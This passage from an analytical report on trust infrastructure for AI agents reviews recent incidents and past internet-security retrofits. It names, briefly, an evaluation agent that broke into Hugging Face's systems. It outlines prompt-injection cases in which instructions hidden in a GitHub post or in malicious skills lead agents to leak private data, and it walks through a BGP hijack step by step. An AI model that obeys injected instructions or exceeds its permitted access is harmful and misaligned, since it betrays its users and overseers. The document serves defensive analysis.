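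A campaign that began in July 2026 was harder to prevent. An attacker copied popular skills for coding agents and published "improved" versions that installed a password-stealing program on Windows. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the security company AIR still found the program in 487 public code repositories on 26 November. Most were copies of other repositories, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people ran it. Both this article and Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* report that one of the skills was still listed on a registry where it had passed three security audits.

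Certification failed in this case because its checks missed the attack. Identity binding might have exposed whoever created the original account, but 20 of the affected repositories belonged to real developers, and the attacker published there with a stolen access token. For those repositories, a verified identity would have led investigators to the victims. A token that expired quickly or worked for only one repository would probably have done more to limit the damage.

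A system can give users or agents too much access even when no one has stolen anything. In June 2025 the work-management company Asana discovered that a bug in its MCP feature could expose one customer's projects and tasks to other customers. Even if the system had identified every user and agent correctly, it could still have shown them the wrong data. Independent testing before release might have found the bug, and good logs would have helped Asana work out who had seen what.

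Companies that supply trust infrastructure are also targets. The login company WorkOS and two other companies disclosed hacks in November 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*). Shared identity providers such as Microsoft Passport are attractive targets because one breach can affect many companies.

### Why identity doesn't stop prompt injection

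Criminals have started using prompt injection, though it is hard to say how much damage it has caused by itself. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), drawing on research by Google's threat-intelligence team, describes a criminal group called TeamPCP that planted credential-stealing malware in widely used software packages. The group sold what it stole or passed it to extortion gangs.

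TeamPCP was already stealing credentials when, in April 2026, it began using a newer program that also tampered with the workspaces of AI coding assistants and used prompt injection to avoid detection. Its older program did neither, so the thefts didn't depend on the injected instructions, though these may have helped the group steal more or escape notice for longer.

An agent ID would not have solved this problem, because an injected instruction doesn't change the agent's identity. Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, explains that a malicious skill acts through the agent's own logged-in sessions. If a hidden instruction in a hotel review caused the traveller's agent to buy a different flight, the airline would still receive a request from a real customer's agent with a genuine ID.

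In one demonstration from Maheshwar's timeline, researchers put instructions in a public GitHub post, and an AI assistant that read the post copied private data into a public place. The assistant had a valid token for everything it did. The attack worked because that token covered both public and private projects, so a narrower one would have limited the leak. Requiring human approval before the assistant published anything might also have stopped it.

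Agent identity could help investigators after an attack, but mostly by identifying the victim's agent. To find the attacker, they would also need a record of what the agent read before it acted. An agent might read hundreds of web pages in an hour, and keeping a complete record of them would raise privacy problems.

### Attackers who run their own agents

The Google research also describes criminals who used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. In November 2026, Switzerland's cyber-security agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The agency reported no major disruption, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

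A registry of agents would not have constrained these attackers, because they had no reason to register. AI companies can sometimes detect criminals who use their models, but attackers can evade that detection too. Google suspects that one group broke into cloud systems and ran an open-weight model there, where no AI provider could monitor it.

Organisations could refuse requests from agents without an ID, but they would first have to recognise them as agents. Italy's incident-response team warns that each action by such an agent looks like normal traffic from a person or program. To keep the attackers out, a service would have to check the identity of every visitor, human or not, which may be reasonable for a bank but not for a public website.

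Ordinary security measures would have been more useful. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reports that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and missing authentication. Agents now find these weaknesses faster and more cheaply.

Incident reporting also helped, though it couldn't undo the break-ins. The Swiss victims came forward voluntarily, and their government warned other organisations within days, which gave them a chance to fix the same weaknesses. Agent IDs would help more when the agent belongs to a company that wants to behave responsibly. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, Hugging Face could have learned much sooner from an ID that the agent came from an OpenAI evaluation, if the agent had kept the ID attached.

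The six incidents compare like this:

| Incident | Might have prevented it | Might have limited it | Might have helped to trace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana bug, 2025 | Independent testing | Stricter separation of customers' data | Logs of who saw what |
| Fake Postmark server, 2025 | Proof of who published it | Approval that shows every recipient | Publisher's verified identity |
| TeamPCP thefts, 2026 | Better vetting of software packages | Credentials that expire quickly | Records of what agents read |
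| Fake coding skills, 2026 | Better audits | Tokens that work for one repository | Publisher's identity, except where the attacker used stolen accounts |
| Six-hour credential theft, 2026 | Ordinary security | Credentials that expire quickly | Little, since the attackers ran their own agents |
| Swiss attacks, 2026 | Ordinary security | Fast incident reports | Little, for the same reason |

An ID for each agent would probably not have prevented any of these incidents. Vetting add-ons and restricting credentials look more valuable, and a company or registry can introduce both without waiting for a global standard. The incidents therefore support the harm claim for some parts of trust infrastructure but not for the whole system. But they are only examples, and they come from a period when agents rarely traded with strangers' agents. If such trade becomes common, IDs could become much more important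 because agents could cheat and return under new names.

### What the incident record can't show

Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. A company may stay silent for fear of bad publicity, and a person may never connect a fraudulent payment with the skill that stole their password months earlier. The Swiss cases came to light only because the victims chose to report them. A rise in reports could mean more attacks, better detection or greater willingness to report.

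There is also no baseline rate. If 50 of 500,000 users lose money through an agent, the rate is one in 10,000, but some of them may have lost money anyway. *MalSkillBench* describes most of its malicious skills as familiar attacks on software users, adapted to a new setting. Someone who was fooled by a fake skill might otherwise have downloaded a fake game. To measure the extra harm, researchers would need to compare how often theft affects similar people who do and don't use agents.

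Many of the available counts come from companies that sell protection. Koi, Snyk and Bitdefender all promoted their own scanning tools alongside their findings. Their evidence of individual attacks is detailed and often checkable, but these companies have little reason to publicise months without attacks. Even late in the year, the headline figures were mostly counts of malicious files. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a count by the security company Acronis, which doesn't show how many people lost anything.

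## How internet protocols were secured after they were in use

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself from machine to machine, and Morris could not stop it. Bommasani and colleagues write that it compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Morris became the first person convicted under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

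The worm also led to an early piece of trust infrastructure. Within weeks, the US defence research agency funded the CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, to collect reports of attacks and help organisations respond. Other teams followed, and in 1990 they formed an international forum to share information. Response teams were easy to add late because they could help even the first organisation that called and didn't require changes to any protocol.

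Bommasani and colleagues draw a more pessimistic lesson. In their account, policymakers responded to individual incidents without changing the underlying structure, until the flaws had "effectively become locked in" and the chance to secure the internet's foundations had passed. If that is right, it strongly supports the retrofit claim.

The Morris worm is weak evidence that security must come before deployment. It spread through bugs in two common programs, through guessed passwords, and through tools that let users of one machine log in to another without a password. Administrators patched the bugs within days, and SSH later replaced the login tools. Rosasco and Larochelle's *Lessons from the Success of SSH* calls that replacement one of the "rare successes" in which a more secure technology largely displaced an entrenched one.

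The California report's cost figures don't settle the question either. The report puts the cost of the missed opportunity at "millions of dollars annually" but consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which for the United States would be at least $250 billion a year. Neither figure separates losses caused by old protocols from those caused by careless companies or stolen passwords.

The history of internet protocols is a better test of whether trust infrastructure must come first. The original designs for web connections, email, routing and domain names accepted data without verifying who sent it, and engineers tried to secure all four after people had come to depend on them.

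### Why a useful fix can stall

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, explain why users may not adopt a security protocol that would benefit them all. Suppose a new protocol costs each user 2 units and is worth 3 to each user once everyone has it. Each user would gain 1 unit if everyone adopted it, but the first adopter pays 2 and gets nothing.

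In their model, people adopt once the benefit exceeds the cost. When a fraction *x* of users has adopted, each adopter's benefit is

*B*(*x*) = ln(1 + *Qx*), where *Q* = e^*M* − 1

and *M* is the benefit at full adoption. The logarithm means that each new adopter adds less than the one before. If the cost is *c*, adoption sustains itself once *x* passes (e^*c* − 1)/(e^*M* − 1). With *M* = 3 and a cost of 2, that tipping point is 33% of users. Halving the cost lowers it to 9%, so a modest subsidy can make a large difference.

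Authentication also works poorly when only some senders use it. An unsigned email that claims to come from an airline is a forgery if the airline signs all its email, but it may be genuine if the airline hasn't adopted signatures. Recipients who accept unsigned email therefore get little protection, while those who reject it lose genuine messages.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that refusing every unsigned message would cost a user 4 units if nobody signed, and that this cost falls in proportion as others adopt. Even with the cheaper protocol, the tipping point rises from 9% to about 61%:

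| Cost of adopting | Cost of refusing everyone who hasn't adopted | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 4 | 61% |

Ozment and Schechter describe several ways to get adoption of a security protocol past the tipping point. A government or industry can subsidise the protocol, bundle it with something immediately useful, or require some users to adopt it. A large organisation may also gain enough from using the protocol internally to justify adopting it, which is how SSH spread. For authentication, it helps if senders can announce in a trustworthy way that they sign every message. Recipients can then reject unsigned messages from those senders and keep accepting them from everyone else.

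They ruled out an internet-wide mandate because no government could enforce one. They did not foresee that browser makers would come close to imposing one.

### Web connections

Anyone who controls a machine between a browser and a site can read or change pages sent over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol. HTTPS prevents this, and online shops have used it for card details since the mid-1990s.

Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to adopt HTTPS, but this did not lead the rest of the web to adopt it. Ozment and Schechter report that fewer than 300,000 certificates were in use in 2006, compared with 40 million registered .com names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Browsers still tried the insecure version of a site first, and most visitors couldn't tell whether they were using the secure one.

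In October 2010 a free browser add-on called Firesheep made the danger of encrypting only the login page obvious by letting anyone on an open Wi-Fi network take over the accounts of other people who were using sites such as Facebook. Several large sites then began encrypting whole visits.

Smaller sites needed a cheaper way to adopt HTTPS and a stronger reason to do so. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certification authority, began offering the public free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. Browser makers meanwhile discouraged HTTP, and in July 2018 Chrome began labelling every HTTP page "Not secure". *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from about 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020.

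Nobody can say how much of this came from free certificates and how much from the warnings, because the two overlapped. Together they changed each site's incentives, since certificates were free and the warning made a site look bad whether or not other sites had switched.

Progress then largely stopped. In 2025 HTTPS carried 98% of page loads from public sites on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac. Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining HTTP traffic and found that for many, switching wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention", which is also the problem with the forgotten MCP servers.

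Google responded by making the insecure option harder to use. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that in October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. Google had first tried this on a small percentage of users, and the median user saw less than one warning a week. The rule became practical only after milder measures had moved nearly everyone to HTTPS. In 2015 it would have interrupted people constantly, and many would have learned to click through the warnings or changed browsers.

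### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

With HTTPS, browsers accept a certificate for any site from any certification authority on their list, so one bad authority endangers every site. In July 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Someone used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

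DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and didn't tell the public. The news came out in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran saw a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys Google used. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and the company went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government had to replace certificates on its websites.

Certificate Transparency, which engineers first standardised in 2013, makes false certificates easier to discover. It works like this:

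1. The authority submits each certificate to public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include it.
3. The browser refuses a certificate that arrives without enough of these promises.
4. Site owners, or services they hire, watch the logs for certificates they didn't request.

A log combines its entries into a tree of hashes with a single hash at the top. If the log's operator altered an old entry, the top hash would change and auditors could notice. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries takes only about 30 hashes, because each one halves the number of places the certificate could be.

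Chrome required logging for all new publicly trusted certificates from the end of April 2018, less than seven years after the DigiNotar breach. This was quick because certification authorities, log operators and browser makers did the work, and most site owners did not have to do anything. The logs can expose a false certificate but cannot prevent one from being issued, and they help little if nobody monitors them.

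Browser makers can now force some changes in months. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use a common type of key, as part of its preparation for attacks by quantum computers. According to Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), about one in four unexpired certificates comes from such an authority, but nearly all of them will expire before the deadline. Most site owners will get the new kind of certificate at their next renewal without noticing.

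Expiry dates therefore make retrofits much easier. An agent's credential that lasted 90 days would give its issuer four chances a year to bring in a better design, while a long-lived API key provides no such chance. But the DigiNotar breach shows a risk for agent identity. If an airline accepts agent certificates from 50 issuers on equal terms, an attacker needs to break into only the weakest issuer.

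### Email

SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, dates from 1982 and lets a sender claim any address. Spam and phishing, in which criminals pose as banks or other trusted organisations, exposed the problem gradually rather than in a single incident.

SPF and DKIM, published as specifications in 2006 and 2007 respectively, each addressed part of the problem of forged email. Under SPF, the owner of a domain, such as an airline, publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. DKIM adds a digital signature, and the domain owner publishes the public key for checking it. Ozment and Schechter note that DKIM, unlike SPF, can also stop forgeries by someone on the path between sender and recipient.

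Neither SPF nor DKIM fully protects the sender address that a reader sees. SPF checks a return address that email programs usually hide, and a criminal can add a valid DKIM signature for their own domain. DMARC, which a group of large email companies and senders introduced in 2012, requires the domain that passed one of these checks to match the visible one. It also lets the domain's owner tell recipients to take no special action on messages that fail, send them to the spam folder, or reject them. Ozment and Schechter said authentication needed this kind of announcement.

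Rejecting email that failed authentication caused problems, as their model predicts. In 2014, Yahoo and AOL disrupted mailing lists across the internet by telling other providers to reject unauthenticated email from their domains. A mailing list resends its members' messages from its own server, often with small changes, so legitimate messages looked forged.

Most senders had little reason to do the work until the biggest email providers demanded it. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three systems. Gmail defined a bulk sender as anyone sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to its users. Google later said that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%. Microsoft introduced a similar rule for its consumer email service in 2025.

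By 2025, about 18 years after SPF and DKIM were published, a company could not reliably send bulk email to the largest consumer services without authentication. A shop that depends on marketing emails has to authenticate them to keep reaching its Gmail customers, even if few other shops do. The mail providers had a reason to require authentication because they pay to filter spam and lose users when it gets through.

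This overstates how well people are protected, because the rules accept a DMARC record under which recipients take no action on messages that fail. DMARC also proves only which domain sent a message, and an agent ID would have the same limit. A thief can register a domain that looks like the airline's, set up all three systems correctly, and pass every check.

### Routing

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) does not verify the routes that networks announce, which made the accidental YouTube outage of 2008 possible. Engineers had proposed secure versions years earlier, but internet providers did not adopt them.

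The fix that spread, Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), checks only which network starts a route. The holder of a block of addresses signs a record naming the network allowed to announce the block and the smallest piece of it that network may announce separately. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the record. The core standards came out in 2012, but signed records did not cover a majority of IPv4 routes until 1 May 2024, according to NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024).

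By February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid. But a signature does nothing unless other networks check it, and APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that only 26.6% of measurement points were in networks that did. Signing takes little effort and usually carries little risk, although mistakes can be serious. North Korea took its own small internet offline with a badly configured record. Rejecting routes is riskier, because a network that starts doing so may cut off its own customers over somebody else's mistake.

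*Are We Actually There?* (Shulman, Vogel and Waidner, 2026) reports that a White House roadmap of September 2024 attributed slow adoption largely to poor understanding and low priority. Both may matter, but Ozment and Schechter's explanation better fits the gap between signing and checking, because engineers who understand RPKI well enough to sign their routes still put off checking, which could lose them traffic.

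A few large organisations can speed this up. Between April and July 2026, China's national registry published records for the country's biggest providers, and coverage there rose from 4% to 81%, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. Large networks can also protect small ones by refusing to pass on bad routes. Kentik finds that routes that fail the check rarely reach more than a third of the internet, even though most networks still don't check.

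This works much better against accidents than against a determined attacker. On 28 August 2026 someone hijacked addresses belonging to the hosting company Hetzner and used by the software company Softaculous. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, explains how the attack got past the safeguards:

1. Hetzner normally announced a block of 65,536 addresses. Its signed record also allowed separate announcements of pieces as small as 256 addresses.
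2. The attacker announced one of those pieces and falsely listed Hetzner as the origin. The announcement matched the record, so it passed the RPKI check.
3. Routers prefer the most specific route, so traffic for those 256 addresses went to the attacker.
4. The attacker asked Let's Encrypt for a certificate. Let's Encrypt checks from several places in the world that an applicant controls a site, but the checks went to the attacker as well.
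5. With a genuine certificate, the attacker sent a malicious update to customers' servers without causing a certificate warning.

Softaculous' *Security Incident* (2026) estimates that whenever the false route was spreading, a server had about a 72% chance of being on a network that sent this traffic to the attacker. Only a few servers received the malicious update, partly because the route kept dropping out.

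Existing tools could have limited the attack. Madory argues that a stricter record from Hetzner would have kept the false route from spreading so widely, and Let's Encrypt's checks could then have caught it. However, a forged path can still pass an origin check. APNIC's *Beyond origin validation* (2026) predicts that as origin checks spread, attackers will gain less from older kinds of hijack and turn to methods that nobody checks for.

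### Domain names

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. The original protocol accepts a reply that appears to match the question, without proof that it came from the right source.

Engineers published a first standard for signed replies, DNSSEC, in 1997 and a major revision in 2005. The operator of the root, the top level, signs the key for .com, the operator of .com signs the key for example.com, and the owner of example.com signs its own records. A computer that knows the root's key can check each signature in this chain. The owner of example.com gets limited value from signing until the operators of the levels above have signed, and the root's operator did not do so until July 2010.

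By then the danger was well known. In 2008, as Kaplan recounts in *Trust net*, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a practical way to plant false addresses in shared DNS servers. A false reply had to match a number with only 65,536 possible values, and Kaminsky's method let an attacker guess as many times as needed. Software makers responded with a coordinated patch that also varied a second number, which raised the possible combinations to as many as four billion.

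The patch probably reduced the pressure to adopt DNSSEC, even though it only made forgery harder and didn't authenticate DNS responses. Each operator who installed it benefited immediately, without waiting for anyone else, and the emergency was over once most had done so.

Subsidies, government requirements and bundling were not enough to get DNSSEC widely adopted, although Ozment and Schechter had expected they would be. *Retrofitting Security into Network Protocols* (2014) describes adoption as still limited more than 15 years after standardisation, with many installations vulnerable because they were set up incorrectly. In 2024 fewer than one in ten .com names were signed, but roughly a third of internet users relied on DNS servers that checked signatures.

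An airline still has little reason to sign its DNS records with DNSSEC. If a thief forges its address, HTTPS will usually expose the fake site, because the thief has no certificate for the airline's name. Signing also adds a risk, because if the airline lets a signature expire, its real site becomes unreachable for everyone whose DNS server checks signatures. No major browser warns visitors about an unsigned name, so the airline doesn't scare visitors away by ignoring DNSSEC.

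### When late fixes succeed

| Protocol | First version of the fix | Progress | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web connections | 1995 | 95–99% of page loads in Chrome by about 2020 | Free certificates and browser warnings |
| Email | 2006–07 | Required of bulk senders by the largest consumer services by 2025 | Mail providers' rules |
| Routing | 2012 | Signatures valid for 60% of IPv4 routes in February 2026, with much less checking | Registries and large networks |
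| Domain names | 1997 | Fewer than one in ten .com names signed in 2024 | No comparable pressure |

"Locked in" is a fair description of domain names but too strong for the web. It partly fits routing and email, which are better protected than they used to be but still have their original security gaps. It is also unclear whether the early internet could easily have been secured, because cryptography was slow on the computers of the 1980s, and patents and US export rules restricted it for years afterwards. IETF Journal's *Security Protocol Failures* adds that the internet's designers did consider security early, and attributes later failures more to misjudging risks and users' needs than to technical problems.

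Retrofits worked best where a few organisations controlled access to something others wanted and could refuse the insecure method without losing much themselves. Chrome had this power over websites, and Gmail had it over bulk senders. A small network that rejects bad routes has much less influence and may lose customers. The organisations with influence also needed a reason to use it, and the fix had to be cheap for everyone who had to comply. If Chrome had blocked HTTP when certificates cost hundreds of dollars, it would have shut out many small sites.

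App stores, card networks and the largest AI companies might play this role for agents, but they could then become gatekeepers, as Microsoft tried to do with Passport.

Even the successful retrofits were slow, whereas the earlier worked example assumed that a retrofit would take one year. With that example's invented numbers, deploying early stays ahead of waiting only if the retrofit is finished within 25 months, and none of these four was finished in anywhere near that time. But the example also set losses at 40% of benefits. If losses were 4% of benefits, early deployment would stay ahead even if the retrofit took almost 21 years. The internet's losses may well have been that small compared with its benefits, so decades of insecure protocols don't show that people should have waited.

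It is also hard to tell in advance which retrofits will work. In 2006, HTTPS had been available for 11 years, but its deployment amounted to less than 1% of the number of .com names. DNSSEC had a new standard, government money and a plan for adoption. An observer judging by those signs would probably have expected DNSSEC to do better, but HTTPS turned out to be the more successful of the two.

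## Technologies launched with safeguards, and technologies that got them after disasters

Engineers added security to the internet's protocols after people had come to depend on them. The designers of digital mobile phones and of Apple's App Store built in safeguards before launch, and each system can be compared with a less protected rival. American factories, by contrast, had used steam boilers for decades before engineers wrote a national safety code.

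### Cloned phones

The first mobile phones used analogue signals and identified themselves by broadcasting numbers that anyone with the right scanner could read. American phones sent two numbers, one for the handset and one for the customer's account. A criminal could program a stolen pair into another phone in 10 to 15 minutes, according to *Cellular Telephone Cloning*, a report for the US Sentencing Commission (Biderman, Blanchard and colleagues, 2000). The network then charged the victim for both phones' calls, although phone companies usually absorbed the loss.

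Ross Anderson describes the resulting trade in cloned phones in the textbook chapter *Telecom System Security* (2001). Dealers waited at known spots with the phones while immigrants and students queued to call home cheaply. Other criminals used "tumblers", phones that switched to a different stolen identity for each call. When thieves could no longer collect enough identities by scanning at airports, they set up fake base stations near busy roads, and passing phones tried to register with them.

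*Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* (Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff, 2001) reports that cell phone fraud was costing the American industry about $800 million a year by 1995. The *Mobile Telecommunications Factbook* lists fraud as a major reason why people cancelled their service. Yet according to Anderson, mobile phone sales worldwide were growing by 30–50% a year, so distrust cost phone companies money but didn't stop the technology from spreading.

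The companies then fixed much of the problem on the old networks. Their computers looked for impossible patterns, such as calls from New York and Los Angeles within an hour. In Britain, Vodafone nearly eliminated cloning on its analogue network by recognising small differences between handsets' radio signals, though it had to modify its base stations. Its competitor Cellnet blocked international calls from analogue phones. Manufacturers could also add proper authentication to analogue equipment, but RCR Wireless' *Carriers Combating `Clone 'n Roam' Fraud in Markets* explains that the cost and time needed to refit networks slowed this.

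Total American wireless fraud losses fell from over $800 million in 1996, or 4% of revenue, to around $150 million in 1998, according to RCR Wireless' *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?* (1999). Half of the 1998 losses came from subscription fraud, in which someone opens an account with false details, leaving about $75 million from cloning and other technical fraud. The industry's trade association credited an "arsenal of containment tools" rather than any one fix, RCR Wireless reported in another article.

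This retrofit was much faster than those for email and routing. Phone companies bore the fraud losses themselves, and each could protect its own network without waiting for the others. The case counts against the claim that safeguards are always hard to add later, although the fraud had already cost a great deal before the safeguards were in place.

### How GSM stopped cloning

GSM, the digital standard that replaced analogue phones in Europe, launched in 1992. Its designers wanted it to be at least as secure as a landline. Each customer received a SIM card holding a subscriber number and a 128-bit secret key, and the customer's home network kept a copy of the key. Anderson's later chapter *Phones* (2020) sets out how the network checks a phone:

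1. The phone sends its subscriber number, which the local network passes to the home network.
2. The home network picks a random number and encrypts it with the customer's secret key. The result contains an expected response and a temporary key for encrypting the call.
3. The home network gives all three values to the local network, which sends only the random number to the phone.
4. The SIM does the same calculation, and the phone returns its response.
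5. If the response matches, the local network accepts the phone and both sides use the temporary key.

In symbols, where *K* is the secret key, {random number}*K* = (response, temporary key). A thief who records the exchange gets the answer to only one challenge and can't use it when the network sends a different one. The secret key stays in the SIM and the home network, so the thief can't copy it from the radio signal. A foreign network can also check a visiting phone without learning its key.

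The design had several weaknesses:

- **Fake base stations.** The phone proves its identity to the network, but the network doesn't prove its identity to the phone. An eavesdropper can therefore pose as a base station. When engineers designed GSM, a base station filled a room and cost $100,000, so ignoring this threat may have seemed reasonable. A cheap software radio can now do the job.
- **A secret algorithm.** Most networks used a calculation called Comp128, which the industry tried to keep secret. After the design leaked, researchers found that about 60,000 carefully chosen challenges were enough to extract the key from a SIM. Anderson thinks public scrutiny would probably have exposed the flaw.
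- **Weak encryption.** For political reasons, the designers decided against strong cryptography, as *Security in the GSM network* explains. Some countries received an even weaker version.

The Comp128 flaw was much less useful to criminals than the analogue one. To exploit it, they needed the victim's SIM for several hours, whereas a thief targeting analogue phones could collect numbers from hundreds of strangers at an airport. In 2001 Anderson knew of no reliable report of outsiders committing fraud by attacking GSM's authentication protocol. Criminals instead bought phones with stolen credit cards, used false identities or bribed staff.

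It is hard to tell how much crime shifted to other forms. Clarke and colleagues found little sign that American cloners had switched to other kinds of phone fraud, while RCR Wireless reported that subscription fraud was likely to overtake cloning in 1999. Both can be true, since total losses had fallen by more than 80%. Robbery also became more common as phones spread. Anderson cites figures showing that mobile phone crime rose by 190% between 1995 and 2002 while the number of subscribers rose by 600%, so crime per subscriber fell by almost 60%.

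The fake base station problem lasted much longer. Third-generation networks, which opened in 2003–04, made the network prove its identity too, but an attacker could still make a phone fall back to the older system. *GSM Security* concludes that designers should leave a margin beyond known attacks, because radical changes are difficult once a system is in wide use. GSM supports both sides of the retrofit argument, since building in phone authentication from the start stopped mass cloning, but the network authentication that the designers left out proved very hard to add.

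### Apple's review and Google's open market

Apple released the iPhone in June 2007 and initially told outside developers to write web apps for its browser. In a letter that October, which Elmer-DeWitt (2007) reprinted in *Steve Jobs*, Jobs promised them tools for making programs that ran directly on the phone, but said they would have to wait until February. He said Apple needed the time to protect users from malware, since viruses had already spread between other phones. He also praised Nokia for requiring apps on some new phones to have a digital signature from a known developer.

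The months before Apple allowed such apps were only partly a cautious staged release. Some developers were already writing their own anyway, and Elmer-DeWitt read the change of policy as an admission that Apple's programmers couldn't do everything.

The App Store opened in July 2008. Apple reviewed each app and signed those it approved, and iPhones would not run any others. Google opened its Android Market that October without an approval process. Google (2008) wanted developers to have "an open and unobstructed environment" in which they could publish in three steps. Android offered some protection by keeping apps separate from each other and showing users what access each app required. Google could also remove known malware from phones remotely, a form of rollback.

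*A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild* (Felt, Finifter and colleagues, 2011) covers every malicious program known to have spread on three phone systems between January 2009 and June 2011. Symbian, used mainly on Nokia phones, had its own review and signing process, but owners could also install unreviewed apps, which had limited powers.

| System | Review before release | Malicious programs | How they got through |
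|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Every app in the only official store | 4 | All attacked phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions |
| Android | None | 18 | No review to pass |
| Symbian | Required for the most powerful permissions | 24 | At least 7 passed or evaded the review |

Felt and colleagues knew of no malware in the App Store, which seems to support Apple's approach, but they offer another explanation. More than half of the 46 programs made money by sending text messages to expensive numbers, and the iPhone required the user to confirm every text message. That rule alone may have made the iPhone unattractive to criminals, regardless of how well Apple reviewed apps. Review processes can also fail. Two of the programs evaded Symbian's by tricking victims into revealing their phones' serial numbers, which the attackers registered as "test phones".

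Apple's restrictions also led hobbyists to look for ways to break into their own phones and publish what they found, and Felt and colleagues worried that this helped attackers. Four of the Android programs used break-in methods that hobbyists had published. An estimated 6% of iPhone owners and 15–20% of Android owners had removed their phones' restrictions.

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) notes that few studies have measured malware on real phones. Security companies' annual reports count detections instead of devices.

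*Beyond Google Play* (2018) compares app stores that all serve Android phones, so differences between operating systems don't affect the results. It counts an app as malware if at least ten antivirus programs flag it. By that measure, about 2% of apps in Google's store were malware, compared with almost 5% in Huawei's and a much higher share across the Chinese stores generally. Google had added scanning by then, so the difference is consistent with store checks reducing malware. But the stores also had different customers and developers, which could also explain the difference. Two families of advertising software made up about 44% of the malware in Google's store, and 17% of Google's apps would count as malware if a warning from one antivirus program were enough.

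There is no comparable rate for Apple, partly because its closed system is harder to study. Apple's review didn't catch everything. *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (2021) tracked removals daily for a year and a half and found that some of the removed apps had used spamming techniques. Apple also gave large companies certificates that let their internal apps skip review, and makers of spyware and gambling apps obtained some of these certificates by pretending to be phone companies.

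Both systems grew quickly. *A Survey on Security for Mobile Devices* (La Polla et al., 2013) reproduces figures showing that Android's share of smartphone sales rose from 3.5% to 25.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2010. Apple's share slipped from 17.1% to 16.7%, but its sales almost doubled. By early 2011 each store had well over 300,000 apps, according to *Mobile Malware Madness, and How to Cap the Mad Hatters* (Eisenhaur, Gagnon et al., 2011).

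Android's success is therefore evidence against the adoption claim, and the App Store's success is evidence against the fear that strict checks drive developers away. Android's open market doesn't fully explain its faster growth, because many manufacturers sold Android phones at a wide range of prices, while only Apple made iPhones.

The iPhone was also easier to patch because it had a single manufacturer. In *Phones*, Anderson writes that Apple typically supplied security updates for at least five years, compared with three or fewer for Android. Android fixes had to pass from Google to the phone's manufacturer and often to the mobile network, and any of these companies could neglect its part. Anderson cites a 2015 survey which found that an average of 87% of active Android devices had known security holes over 2011–15.

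Google found it easier to change what it controlled. It added scanning to its store, and from 2014 it offered to scan apps from other sources when they first ran. Early versions of Android asked users to approve all of an app's permissions before installing it, but research from 2012 found that only 17% of people paid attention to them. In 2015 Google switched to Apple's method of asking for a permission when an app first needs it.

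Apple's early safeguards also gave it power over developers. *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (2025) points out that Apple decides which apps people can buy and takes a cut of sales, so security isn't its only reason to insist on review. Anderson puts the cut at 30% and notes that it has led to antitrust cases.

### A century of exploding boilers

Unlike phone fraud, steam boiler failures killed people. The water in a high-pressure boiler is far above its normal boiling point, so if the shell tears, much of the water turns to steam at once. The United States had 159 boiler explosions in 1880, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Engineers founded ASME that same year, but their first aims were to exchange technical information and to meet socially.

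Partial safeguards already existed. Congress had ordered steamboat inspections in 1838 and strengthened the law in 1852, but the law did not cover factories. In 1855 engineers and mill owners in Manchester, England, formed an association that inspected its members' boilers. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected and insured boilers in the United States, and it had good reason to inspect carefully because it had to pay if an insured boiler exploded.

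But inspection protected only those whose employers chose to buy it. British records from the 1860s, after the Manchester association had started work, list nearly 500 explosions and more than 700 deaths. A factory's neighbours and workers bore much of the risk and could do little to make its owner buy insurance.

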